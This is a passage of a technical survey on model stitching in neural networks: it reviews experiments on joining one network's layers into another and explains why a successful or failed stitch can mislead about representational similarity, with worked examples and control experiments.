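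On Inception, relative accuracies were 98.7 to 100.0% for least squares and 99.8 to 100.1% for task training. This gap looks small, but always giving the more common answer for each attribute would already score 87.6%. The baseline matters more for a donor trained on ImageNet. At one of the middle layers, least squares reached 93.5% and task training 98.4%, or 47% and 87% of the recipient's advantage over the baseline.

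The starting point of task training also affected the outcome. From 50 random starts on Tiny-10, most maps reached similar accuracy, but some got stuck at poor solutions. Fifty runs started from the least-squares map did consistently well, and later researchers adopted this starting point. At most layers, averaging two successful maps from different random starts gave another successful map, but at the first three layers of Tiny-10 the average often failed, so the solutions were not always variants of a single map. The weights of one successful map are therefore poor evidence of how the two models' features correspond.

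Csiszárik and colleagues then limited the maps to rank 4, 8 or 16. At each rank, training on the task gave a much better stitched model than the best low-rank fit to the activations. Network P shows why. If donor and recipient both represent prompts as $(10e, m)$, the rank-1 map that best fits the activations keeps the first number, which accounts for 99% of the squared length, and deletes the second, so the stitched model refuses nothing. Training on the task would keep $m$, because the readout uses only $m$.

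### Late layers in early positions

These experiments joined corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every layer to every other. They expected each donor layer to fit only one or two nearby recipient layers. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each with four stages of one or two blocks, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs using maps trained on the task. They used untrained networks as a control for the power of the maps.

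Late donor layers worked in almost any earlier position. If the donor has $I$ layers and the recipient $J$, accuracy was high whenever

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I},$$

that is, whenever the recipient's cut was no deeper, in proportion, than the donor's. Many of these stitched models came close to 90%, about the accuracy of the intact networks. In the opposite direction, from early donor layers to late recipient ones, accuracy fell. The same triangular pattern appeared between the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

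Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers may still hold the information that earlier layers need, or at least the image's class, which may be all the map has to pass on. Alternatively, the map may "hack" the recipient by producing activations that are unlike the recipient's own but still lead to the right answer. To test the second idea, they measured the distance between the outputs of task-trained maps and the recipient's own activations, then did the same for maps trained to match those activations. The task-trained maps' outputs were usually further away, but not by the overwhelming margin they had expected, and they left the question open.

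### A worked example of a misleading map

A small constructed case shows how a map can score well in this way. Each input shows two shapes, and the task is to say whether they match. Let $u$ and $v$ be the first and second shape, coded +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The recipient's early layer holds $(u, v)$. From any pair of numbers $(a, b)$, its upper layers compute the score

$$s(a,b) = |a+b| - |a-b|$$

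and give the answer "same" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The donor's late layer has already compared the shapes and holds $(m, u)$, where $m = uv$ is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

| Input | Donor $(m,u)$ | Recipient $(u,v)$ | After direct matching | After task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle, circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (5, 5) |
| circle, square | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (5, −5) |
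| square, circle | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (5, −5) |
| square, square | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Mean cross-entropy | | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.00005 |

Direct matching recovers $u$ exactly but sets the second number to 0, because no affine function of $m$ and $u$ predicts $v$ better than the average of $v$ does. The score is then 0 for every input, so the stitched model performs at chance.

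Task training can produce the map $T(m,u) = (c,\,cm)$, which discards the shapes and keeps only the comparison. For positive $c$ the score is $2cm$, so every answer is right and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2c})$. This loss falls as $c$ grows, so training keeps increasing $c$ and moving the converted points outwards. At $c=5$, the value in the table, these points lie more than five units from any point the recipient computes, and the stitched model has a lower loss than the intact recipient. By performance alone, the donor's late layer would seem an excellent substitute for the recipient's early one, although the converted activations no longer contain the two shapes.

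The example also reproduces the asymmetry between directions. When the early layer is the donor and the recipient answers according to the sign of $m$, the map has to compute $uv$ from $u$ and $v$. An affine function can have the right sign for at most three of the four inputs.

### Detecting out-of-distribution activations

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether this happens in real networks. They trained ten ResNet-18s (eight blocks each) and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti, twelve blocks each) on CIFAR-10. Networks of the same type differed only in their random starting weights. They report average accuracies of 93.6% for the ResNets and 88.9% for the transformers. They fitted each map by least squares on 100 training images, and for task loss matching they then trained this map on the labels for 30 epochs.

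Their experiments began with two checks that any measure of similarity between layers should pass. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks of the same design, the most similar layer should be the one at the same depth. The table shows how often each measure picked the right layer. "Direct matching, accuracy" scores a layer pair by the stitched model's relative accuracy, and "direct matching, distance" scores it by how closely the converted activations fit the target activations.

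| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
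| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Random choice | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Projection-weighted CCA, an index built from correlations between linear combinations of neurons, did no better than chance between networks. The strongest evidence against task loss matching is in the first two columns, where it ranked a transformer layer as most similar to itself in only about a quarter of cases. The maps started from least-squares fits, which pass this check every time, so training them on labels caused the failure. A ceiling effect probably contributed, because many layer pairs had relative accuracies of 0.98 to 1.00 and tiny differences decided which ranked first. But the ceiling effect is itself a weakness of the method, since a measure that gives nearly all pairs the top score cannot show how they differ.

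Balogh and Jelasity call it self-stitching when donor and recipient are the same network. Joining block 8 to the layers after block 1 makes the network run blocks 2 to 8 twice, whereas joining block 1 to the layers after block 8 skips them. To find out what the maps produced, they trained a separate detector for each layer in three steps:

1. The detector, itself a full-sized classifier, learned to predict an image's class from the recipient's own activations at that layer.
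2. Further training taught it to separate ordinary activations from unusual ones, by assigning low energy to activations from CIFAR-like images and high energy to activations from a collection of unrelated images. The energy of an activation $h$ is $E(h) = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c(h)}$, where $z_c(h)$ is the detector's raw score for class $c$.
3. Balogh and Jelasity compared the energies of converted activations with those of the recipient's own on the same kind of images.

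They summarise the comparison with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen converted activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means that the detector cannot separate the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them completely. These are some of the results for task-trained maps within ResNet-18:

| Donor layer → recipient layer | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
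|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 6 → 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 → 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 → 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 → 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 → 8 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The last block's activations worked perfectly in place of the first block's, but the detector distinguished every converted activation from the real ones. This is direct evidence for the hacking explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm. Even when the ideal map was the identity, as for layer 6, training moved the activations away from those the network normally computes. A few values were far below 0.5, such as 0.10 from layer 8 to layer 7, and these also indicate a difference because the converted activations then have lower energy than the real ones.

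Directly matched maps, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the detector did not flag the activations as out-of-distribution. Balogh and Jelasity also ruled out resizing as the cause of out-of-distribution activations, since task training produced them even in a ResNet whose layers all had the same grid size. On ImageNet, five epochs of task training were enough to make distant transformer layers appear similar.

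Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching. In further tests on three datasets, the accuracy of directly matched models tracked differences in what a linear probe could decode, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98. But the evidence for direct matching is much stronger for ResNets than for transformers. In transformers, direct matching scored by accuracy found the corresponding layer in another network in only 11.85% of cases, just above chance. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are *not* functionally similar, reasoning that if even a map trained on the task fails, a stricter one would too.

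### Fitting the recipient's later activations

Both recommendations run into difficulties in larger models. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched two 24-layer image transformers, DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text. Their maps were small two-layer networks, more flexible than affine maps. Direct matching made the converted activations almost equal to the recipient's at the cut, but the recipient's frozen layers amplified the small remaining error, so the activations at the last layer still differed considerably, especially after an early cut.

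Task training from a random start also failed after early cuts. With DINOv2 as donor and a cut after layer 2, the stitched model classified 25.1% of satellite images correctly, although a linear probe reached 46.7% on DINOv2 alone and 53.5% on SigLIP2. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the long stack of frozen layers between the loss and the map, which makes the map hard to train. They first trained it to reproduce the recipient's final activations,

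$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\lVert g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))) - g(x)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $g$ stands for the recipient without its classification head, and only then trained it on the labels. The table gives the accuracy after training on the labels from each starting point.

| Start of task training | Cut at layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
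| Direct matching | 33.1% | 57.8% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| Matching the final activations | 51.7% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

A better starting point for the map doubled the accuracy at layer 2 without changing either model or the type of map. A failed task-trained map may therefore reflect poor optimisation rather than incompatible representations. Because the map could learn part of the satellite task, Mai and colleagues also inserted the same trainable module into each individual model. The stitched models still did better than these single models, so the gain did not come only from the extra parameters.

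Matching only the final activations does not constrain the layers in between. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, proposed an objective, FuLA, that fits the recipient's activations at the cut and at every later layer they select. If $g_{j\to l}$ denotes the recipient's layers from $j+1$ to $l$, it is

$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l\ge j} c_l\,\frac{\big\lVert g_{j\to l}(T(f_{\le i}(x))) - g_{\le l}(x)\big\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}\right].$$

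The term for $l=j$ is direct matching, up to scale. Dividing by the size of the recipient's activations makes layers comparable. The weights $c_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. The sum stops before the output layer, so the objective uses neither labels nor output probabilities. But like direct matching, FuLA uses the recipient's own activations as its target, so a perfect fit would reproduce the recipient's answers even on the disagreement set.

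The shapes example shows the effect of the additional terms. Suppose the recipient's next layer computes $(|a+b|, |a-b|)$ and the output layer takes the difference. With equal weights on the two layers, the extreme task-trained map with $c=5$ has a FuLA loss of 4.5, and the direct-matching map has a loss of 0.71. The same task-trained map with $c=1$ has a loss of only 0.5, because it reproduces the next layer exactly. This map gives two squares the representation of two circles, but a detector that examines activations one at a time would find nothing unusual, because the map sends every input to an activation that the recipient does produce.

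Athanasiadis and colleagues compared the objectives on ResNet-18 classifiers, mostly by testing whether the map would learn abilities that neither model had. In one test they fitted the map on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Stitching two ordinary networks with no resistance to such images should not produce a resistant model, but task-trained maps gained accuracy on adversarial examples and lost it on normal images. Direct matching and FuLA remained stable. In another test, the images used to fit the map carried a small marker that revealed their class. Task-trained maps learned to rely on the marker and did worse on clean images. The other two methods were less affected but not immune, particularly when deep layers of a donor trained on ImageNet fed a CIFAR-10 recipient.

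Athanasiadis and colleagues still found the triangular pattern when they fitted the map with FuLA. Late donor layers worked in early recipient positions, and the pattern emerged gradually as the researchers added later layers to the objective. They conclude that the asymmetry is a property of the networks and not merely a side effect of training on labels. This is compatible with the detector results, because late layers may contain enough information to produce the answer while task training also drives the converted activations out of distribution. Direct matching also performed better when they fitted it on the full training set than on the 100 images Balogh and Jelasity used.

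A later version of the paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, changes the images instead of the objective. For each training image $x$, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same donor activations at the cut as $x$ does. They fit the map on these substitute images, with the recipient's response to them as the target. If the recipient responds very differently to a substitute than to $x$, no map can give the right result for both, because the donor's activations for the two images are almost the same.

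Under this stricter test, agreement between the stitched model and the recipient dropped sharply when the two networks relied on different information, and adversarially trained networks were less similar to ordinary ones than standard stitching had suggested. The substitutes also largely stopped the maps from exploiting markers, except when the target was the true label, which does not depend on the recipient's response. FuLA usually gave higher agreement in convolutional networks, while training on the recipient's output probabilities usually did so in transformers. However, training on output probabilities failed a basic check on ViT-Base, a larger vision transformer, because it did not recover the identity map when donor and recipient were the same network.

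## What success and failure of a stitch show

Even when a stitched model performs as well as the intact recipient, the two networks may represent their inputs differently. Experiments published in 2021 seemed to show that a successful stitch meant the representations were the same, but later ones produced equally successful stitches between networks that rely on different features of the input. Failure is ambiguous too, because a badly trained map lowers accuracy just as a real difference between the models does.

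### The argument from a successful stitch

The usual argument has three premises:

1. The map is too weak to perform the task itself.
2. The recipient's upper layers are frozen, so they can give good answers only if the map supplies information they can use.
3. The stitched model does about as well as the intact recipient.

The conclusion from a successful stitch is that the donor's representation holds the information that the recipient uses. *KLAS* still made roughly this argument in May 2026. Bansal and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that two networks of the same design would fail to stitch if their internal representations were very different.

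The second premise doesn't quite support the conclusion. The upper layers can use any activation that falls on the right side of their decision boundaries, whether or not it carries the information they normally receive. Klabunde and colleagues describe the intuition behind stitching as the converse, that swapping layers between similar models should change little. Failure is therefore some evidence of a difference, but success is evidence of similarity only if dissimilar models would usually fail.

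### The evidence from 2021

Bansal and colleagues wanted to decide between two views of what networks learn in training. In the "snowflakes" view, every successful network develops its own representations, which are incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" view, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them.

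The first experiments used pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds. Across six network designs, all trained to classify small photographs, each pair was stitched at a series of layers, and the error stayed within about 3 percentage points of the intact networks'. Pairs trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

Bansal and colleagues then tried donors trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, except for a final linear classifier. The recipient was an ordinary network trained with labels throughout. The penalty was at most about 5 points, and they concluded that the two kinds of training produce similar features. Poor labels also did little harm to the early layers. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects, or trained with half of its labels randomised, still worked about as well in a ten-class recipient as a standard network's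 own layers. This was not true when all the labels were random.

Donors trained with more resources improved weaker recipients. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000, and longer training and wider layers helped in the same way. Stitching had also suggested that the first and last few layers need little data. Bansal and colleagues tested this without stitching by training those layers on 5,000 images, freezing them, and training the rest on the full set. The network came within 2 or 3 points of normal accuracy.

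Their paper says the donor's layers are at least as good as the recipient's when the stitching penalty is "non-negative", but this should be "non-positive". The penalty is the stitched model's loss minus the recipient's, so a gain makes it negative.

They tested the first premise using a donor with random weights. If the map could learn the task by itself, this donor should have worked too. Its penalty was high after late cuts but low after early ones, so a successful early stitch is weak evidence that the donor has learned anything. They also enlarged the map from a 1×1 convolution to as large as 9×9, which hardly changed the error of a stitch between two trained networks.

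The control with an untrained donor network rules out one alternative explanation, that the stitching map solves the task by itself. But an untrained donor cannot do the task, and the argument also requires evidence about donors that do it well using different features. The 2021 experiments did not deliberately include any such donors.

### Stitching a colour classifier into a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built such donors. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave each digit its own background colour, so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. Either cue is then enough to name the class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on four versions of the data:

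- In the correlated version, the colour and the digit always matched.
- In the digit version, the background colour was random and the label was the digit.
- In the colour version, the digit was random and the label was the colour.
- In the colour-only version, the image was a patch of colour with no digit on it.

They then stitched pairs of these networks with the same kind of map that Bansal and colleagues used, training and testing the map on correlated images. The table gives accuracy on those images when the networks are cut before the first residual block.

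| Network | Intact | As donor to the digit network | As recipient of the digit network's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour-only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The stitch between the colour network and the digit network classified 99.9% of images correctly, even though the colour network had learned to ignore digits and the digit network to ignore colour. Stitches from all the trained donors were more accurate than the intact digit network, and those from the correlated and colour donors were more accurate at all five positions where Smith and colleagues cut the networks.

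The table also undermines the idea that a negative penalty identifies the better representation. The colour-only network and the digit network each improved when given the other's layers, so each would have to be better than the other. The digit network also improved when stitched to itself, from 97.8% to 99.5%. The map probably caused this gain by adapting the network to images in which colour had become a useful cue.

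A network trained on colour might still pass on the shape of the digit, since nothing forces its layers to delete it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched the colour-only donor into a recipient trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the map on patches of colour that contained no digits. The recipient had an accuracy of 99.0% on its own digits. The stitched model scored 100% on the colour patches at every position.

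They then repeated the test without a donor. For each class, they drew one random vector of the recipient's input size and added noise to it to make thousands of samples. The digit recipient classified these samples as accurately as it had classified images.

Larger networks gave more mixed results. ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, so Smith and colleagues paired one with a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version in which local texture no longer predicts the class. They also stitched an ImageNet donor, shown ten classes of photographs, into a network trained to recognise ten birds from spectrograms of their songs. The baseline in the last column is the recipient's accuracy on its own task, except that the Stylized recipient was tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

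| Donor → recipient | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise clusters → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

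The birdsong result is striking, but it is weak evidence because the stitched model beat the baseline only when the cut came just before the classifier. The recipient then contributes a single linear layer, so the experiment is close to a linear probe of the ImageNet donor. The noise result is stronger because it already appears when the cut comes before block 3, where much of the recipient still has to run.

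Smith and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. When they stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, the output images looked like digits. They judged the images by eye, so the result is only illustrative.

### Why separable clusters are enough

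A short calculation shows how noise can drive an image classifier. Suppose the donor's activations for class $c$ lie close to a centre $\mu_c$. For each class, choose any point $\nu_c$ that the recipient's upper layers assign to that class. Let the columns of $M$ be the donor's centres and the columns of $N$ the chosen points. If the donor's centres are linearly independent, then $M^{+}M = I$, and the linear map

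$$T(h) = NM^{+}h \quad\text{gives}\quad T(\mu_c) = \nu_c \ \text{ for every class } c.$$

The stitch maps an activation $\mu_c + \varepsilon$ to $\nu_c + NM^{+}\varepsilon$, and the answer is right as long as $NM^{+}\varepsilon$ is too small to push the result across a decision boundary. Ten classes need only ten independent directions, which a layer with hundreds of neurons easily provides. The calculation does not depend on what made the activations cluster, so it works equally well for colours, digits and random vectors.

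A 1×1 convolution has less freedom than this, because it applies the same matrix at every grid position. This may be why noise was harder to stitch into some VGG19 networks, whose early layers have larger grids. In the worst case Smith and colleagues examined, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the map's starting weights.

Two predictions follow from the calculation, and Smith and colleagues tested both. First, if success depends on separation, wider clusters should lower accuracy. When they increased the noise radius from 0.5 to 1.0, the accuracy of a digit recipient fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, compared with 98% for the intact network. Second, because the order of the columns of $N$ is arbitrary, a map should be able to send any class to any other. They cut a greyscale digit network in two, stitched it back together, and trained the map on labels shifted by one, so that an image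 of a 7 had to produce the answer "8". This worked about as well as the intact network after late cuts, but accuracy dropped after early ones. The recipient's upper layers output "8" based on a state in which the same network had represented a 7.

### What survives in the original setting

Several of these experiments differ from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study, in which the recipient could already do the task used to train the map. A greyscale digit network has no correct answer for a patch of red, so training has to create a correspondence between colours and digits. The same is true of the noise clusters, the bird songs and the shifted labels. A defender of stitching could accept all these results and say only that nobody should train a map on a task the recipient cannot perform.

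The coloured-digit experiment answers this objection because the colour network and the digit network both classify the correlated images almost perfectly, and the map was trained on those images with their ordinary labels. The stitch from ImageNet to Stylized ImageNet is also close to the original setting, because both networks sort photographs into the same 1,000 classes. This stitch beat the recipient's baseline from block 3 onwards.

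The coloured-digit result doesn't show which cue the stitched model uses. The donor's layers might pass on the digit's shape even though the donor doesn't use it, and the recipient might then classify by shape as usual. Or the map might turn the donor's colour clusters into activations that the recipient classifies as digits. Both routes give the same answers on images where colour is correlated with the digit.

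Images with conflicting cues would show whether the stitched model relies on shape or colour. Given a 3 on the background colour that belongs to 7, the intact colour network should output "7" and the intact digit network "3". If the stitched model outputs "3", information about shape has passed through the donor's layers. If it outputs "7", the recipient is classifying digits by colour. Smith and colleagues do not report this test, so its outcome can only be inferred. After a late cut, "7" seems likely, because training on colour does little to preserve digit information that far. After an early cut, both cues probably survive, and the map could have learned to rely on either because it was trained only on images where they agreed.

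Either outcome would undermine the standard argument. If the output is "7", the argument's conclusion is false, because the recipient never received the information it normally uses. If the output is "3", the donor's representation does contain that information, but the two networks still use different features, since the donor itself decides by colour.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) came closest to running the test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained donors on photographs with small coloured pixel patterns that revealed the class. These donors scored barely above chance on clean photographs, while the recipient, trained on clean photographs, did about equally well on both kinds. The two networks could therefore classify marked photographs by different means. Ordinary stitching still gave high agreement with the recipient after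 late cuts in ResNet-18, whether the map was trained on labels, on the recipient's outputs or on its activations, so direct matching is not a complete remedy. Agreement soon fell to chance when they instead fitted the map to the recipient's outputs or activations on substitute images, which the donor represents almost identically to the originals.

A stitched model can also learn to rely on patterns that appear only in the images used to fit the map. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured this reliance by placing these patterns on images of the wrong classes at test time and recording how far agreement with the recipient fell. Neither network had seen the patterns during its own training, so the test does not show what a donor trained on the shortcut would pass on.

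### Driving a decision and sharing features

Given Smith and colleagues' results, a successful stitch still shows that the mapped state is sufficient to drive the recipient's decision on the inputs tested. This is true even of the noise clusters, which caused the recipient to give the intended answers. A stitch score provides no direct evidence that both models use the same features, because that claim is about how each model computes its answer from the input.

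A theoretical result locates the boundary between the two claims. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, consider a donor representation $Z_1$, a recipient representation $Z_2$ and a label $Y$. They call $Z_1$ perfectly stitchable into $Z_2$ if some map gives the stitched model the same cross-entropy as the recipient. If the recipient's upper layers make the best possible use of $Z_2$ and the map can be any function, they argue that this is equivalent to

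$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

The condition means that the recipient's representation adds no information about the label once the donor's is known. The two representations may still contain different information about the input. In correlated images, colour and shape each determine the label, so the quantity can be zero even if one network represents only colour and the other only shape. On this account, the stitches between colour and digit networks should have succeeded, as they did.

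The equivalence can fail when the recipient makes mistakes. Suppose the donor's representation reveals the digit on a random half of the images and nothing on the rest, and the recipient's does the same for an independently chosen half. Even with no conversion, the stitched model has the same loss as the recipient. But on a quarter of the images only the recipient's representation reveals the digit, so it adds information about the label. Equal loss therefore shows that the donor has as much information about the label as the recipient, but possibly for different inputs. When the loss is zero, both representations reveal the label on every input, so the equivalence holds.

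Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, Almudévar and Ortega found that stitching in one direction often gave a different result from stitching in the other. They recommend stitching in both directions and taking the lower of the two relative accuracies. This guards against a donor that contains more information than the recipient, but it would not have distinguished the colour and digit networks, which stitched well both ways.

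The number of possible answers also affects how much a successful stitch shows. When Almudévar and Ortega scored the same networks on 20 broad categories instead of 100 narrow ones, nearly all pairs of layers looked at least as similar. A decision between refusing and complying has only two outcomes, so it is an undemanding test. For example, two language models might both refuse to explain how to pick a lock, one because it responds to the words "pick a lock" and the other because it infers a harmful purpose. If every test prompt contains both those words and a harmful purpose, a stitch between the models could reproduce every refusal. Telling the models apart would require a prompt that uses those words without a harmful purpose, such as a question from someone locked out of their own shed.

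### Why a stitch can fail

A low score may mean that the donor's representation lacks information the recipient needs, that the map has the wrong form, that training did not find a good map, or that the two networks arrange their activations in incompatible ways. Mai and colleagues give the clearest evidence on how easily these explanations are confused, because they changed one part of the experiment at a time.

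The previous section described how first fitting the map to the recipient's final activations doubled the accuracy of an early stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 on satellite photographs. When stitching from SigLIP2 to DINOv2, the same change raised accuracy at layer 2 from 38.7% to 53.8%. Poor training of the map therefore caused much of the failure at early layers in both directions.

The form of the map mattered just as much in one direction. With the better training procedure, replacing the two-layer map with a linear one cut accuracy at layer 2 from 51.7% to 26.1% when DINOv2 was the donor, but only from 53.8% to 50.3% when SigLIP2 was. At layer 10, linear maps did about as well as two-layer ones in both directions. A more flexible map can make a failed stitch succeed, but it also makes the first premise of the standard argument harder to defend. Mai and colleagues also tried a more flexible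 map that retrained part of a donor layer and could move information between positions, but it usually did worse than the two-layer map.

A stitch can fail because of differences in layout, even when no information is missing. Bansal and colleagues point out that shuffling the positions in a convolutional network's grid preserves all its information, but a 1×1 convolution cannot undo the shuffle because it never moves information between positions. Mai and colleagues avoided one such mismatch between DINOv2, which divides an image into squares 14 pixels wide, and SigLIP2, which uses squares 16 pixels wide. They used images 336 pixels wide for DINOv2 and 384 pixels wide for SigLIP2, which gave both models a 24 by 24 grid.

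Once these explanations are unlikely, missing information becomes more plausible. The study's best candidate for a case of missing information involves CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. The table compares CLIP with the other two models on the satellite photographs. Rows that name one model twice show self-stitches.

| Donor → recipient | Cut at layer 14 | Cut at layer 22 |
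|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| CLIP → CLIP | 63.1% | 60.7% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 68.1% | 71.9% |
| CLIP → DINOv2 | 65.8% | 64.0% |

At layer 22, CLIP was a poor donor to DINOv2, scoring 64.0%, compared with 69.9% for DINOv2's own layers. The reverse stitch scored 71.9%, so the two layouts are compatible and the training procedure can work for this pair. CLIP's layers also did badly in CLIP itself. At layer 14, CLIP was a good donor. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak donor may discard information the recipient cannot recover, and the drop between the two layers is consistent with CLIP losing details of satellite images late in its processing. A linear probe of the intact models would not have revealed this, since CLIP scored 46.4% and DINOv2 46.7%.

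The failed stitch from Stylized ImageNet to ImageNet has a similar explanation. Smith and colleagues attribute it mainly to how poorly the donor separates the classes. The best stitched model reached 49.2%, not far below the 56.2% that the intact Stylized network achieved on its own images. Whether the stitch counts as a failure also depends on the baseline. Without the donor's layers, the ImageNet recipient scored only 7.2% on stylised images, and every one of these stitches succeeded compared with that score.

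Mai and colleagues also compared individual predictions to see whether the stitched models' results matched the donor's or the recipient's more often. With the cut at layer 22, exactly one of the two self-stitched models was right on 313 of the 1,612 satellite images. With SigLIP2 as the donor and DINOv2 as the recipient, the stitched model's correctness matched the donor's on 202 of these images and the recipient's on 111. With the roles reversed, it matched the donor's on 188 and the recipient's on 125. On photographs of butterfly and moth species, where DINOv2 was clearly more accurate, both stitched models matched DINOv2 more often, whether it was the donor or the recipient. The counts record only whether an answer was right, so two models that were both wrong may have given different answers. Even so, they show that a stitched model with a good score can match either the donor or the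 recipient more often, depending on the task.

### Controls

An experimenter can rule out many of these alternatives by repeating the stitch with one element changed.

A self-stitch shows what the map adds or loses when there is no difference to bridge, so it is a fairer reference than the intact recipient. The colour-only donor appeared to improve the digit network by 2.1 points, but the digit network's self-stitch improved it by 1.7. Mai and colleagues' stitch from SigLIP2 to DINOv2 at layer 22 beat the better of its two self-stitches by 2.3 points, or 37 images. A comparison with linear probes of the intact models would suggest a larger gain (72.2% against 53.5%). A self-stitch that performs badly points to a fault in the map or its training.

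Stitching from an untrained donor measures how much of the score comes from the map, the recipient and whatever information survives random layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this control to quantify unwanted learning by the map. The result depends on the task as well as the networks. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments on photographs, untrained donors failed when cut at late layers. On patches of colour, an untrained donor stitched into the greyscale digit recipient scored 100% at every position, as the trained one had. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the colours perfectly from untrained ResNet-18 layers, so this task can't be used to find out what the donor learned. They also found that untrained donors of a smaller design failed with one random seed and succeeded with others, so the control needs more than one untrained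 donor.

Shuffled pairing tests whether the map relies on a correspondence between individual inputs. If the experimenter pairs each donor activation with the target for a randomly chosen input, the stitched model should perform at chance on new inputs, and a higher score would indicate a leak in the experiment. Shuffling only within classes is more informative because it preserves the class of each input but destroys everything else the two networks might share about it. If direct matching works as well on these pairs as on the true ones, class information is enough to explain the success.

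Smith and colleagues' shifted labels are similar to this control, since they keep the classes intact but attach them to the wrong answers. Their autoencoder experiments are closer to a shuffle within classes. In one version, they paired each category of clothing with a digit and matched the images within each pair at random. The decoder then produced blurry digits, probably because the map could do no better than approximate the average digit of the class. Matching individual encodings instead gave clearer images.

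Stitches are usually tested on held-out inputs, but new images from the same source preserve any accidental link between cues. The colour and digit networks passed an ordinary held-out test. It is stricter to fit the map on one kind of input and test it on another. Mai and colleagues fitted maps on 1.1 million general images, without labels, by matching the recipient's final activations. They froze the maps and trained only a linear classifier for the satellite photographs. With DINOv2 as donor, accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for a map fitted on satellite photographs. In the reverse direction, the figures were 50.0% and 50.8%. A map that only assigned clusters of satellite images to classes could not have transferred like this, although the cut at layer 22 of 24 meant that the recipient did little of the processing.

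Finding out which features drive the decision also requires held-out inputs where the candidate features conflict. For two models that refuse the same requests, these would be harmless prompts that contain alarming words and harmful prompts that don't. The experimenter should keep both kinds out of the map's training data, because a map trained on them could learn to produce the right answer from whichever feature the donor supplies.

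## Whether similarity scores predict the effect of a transplant

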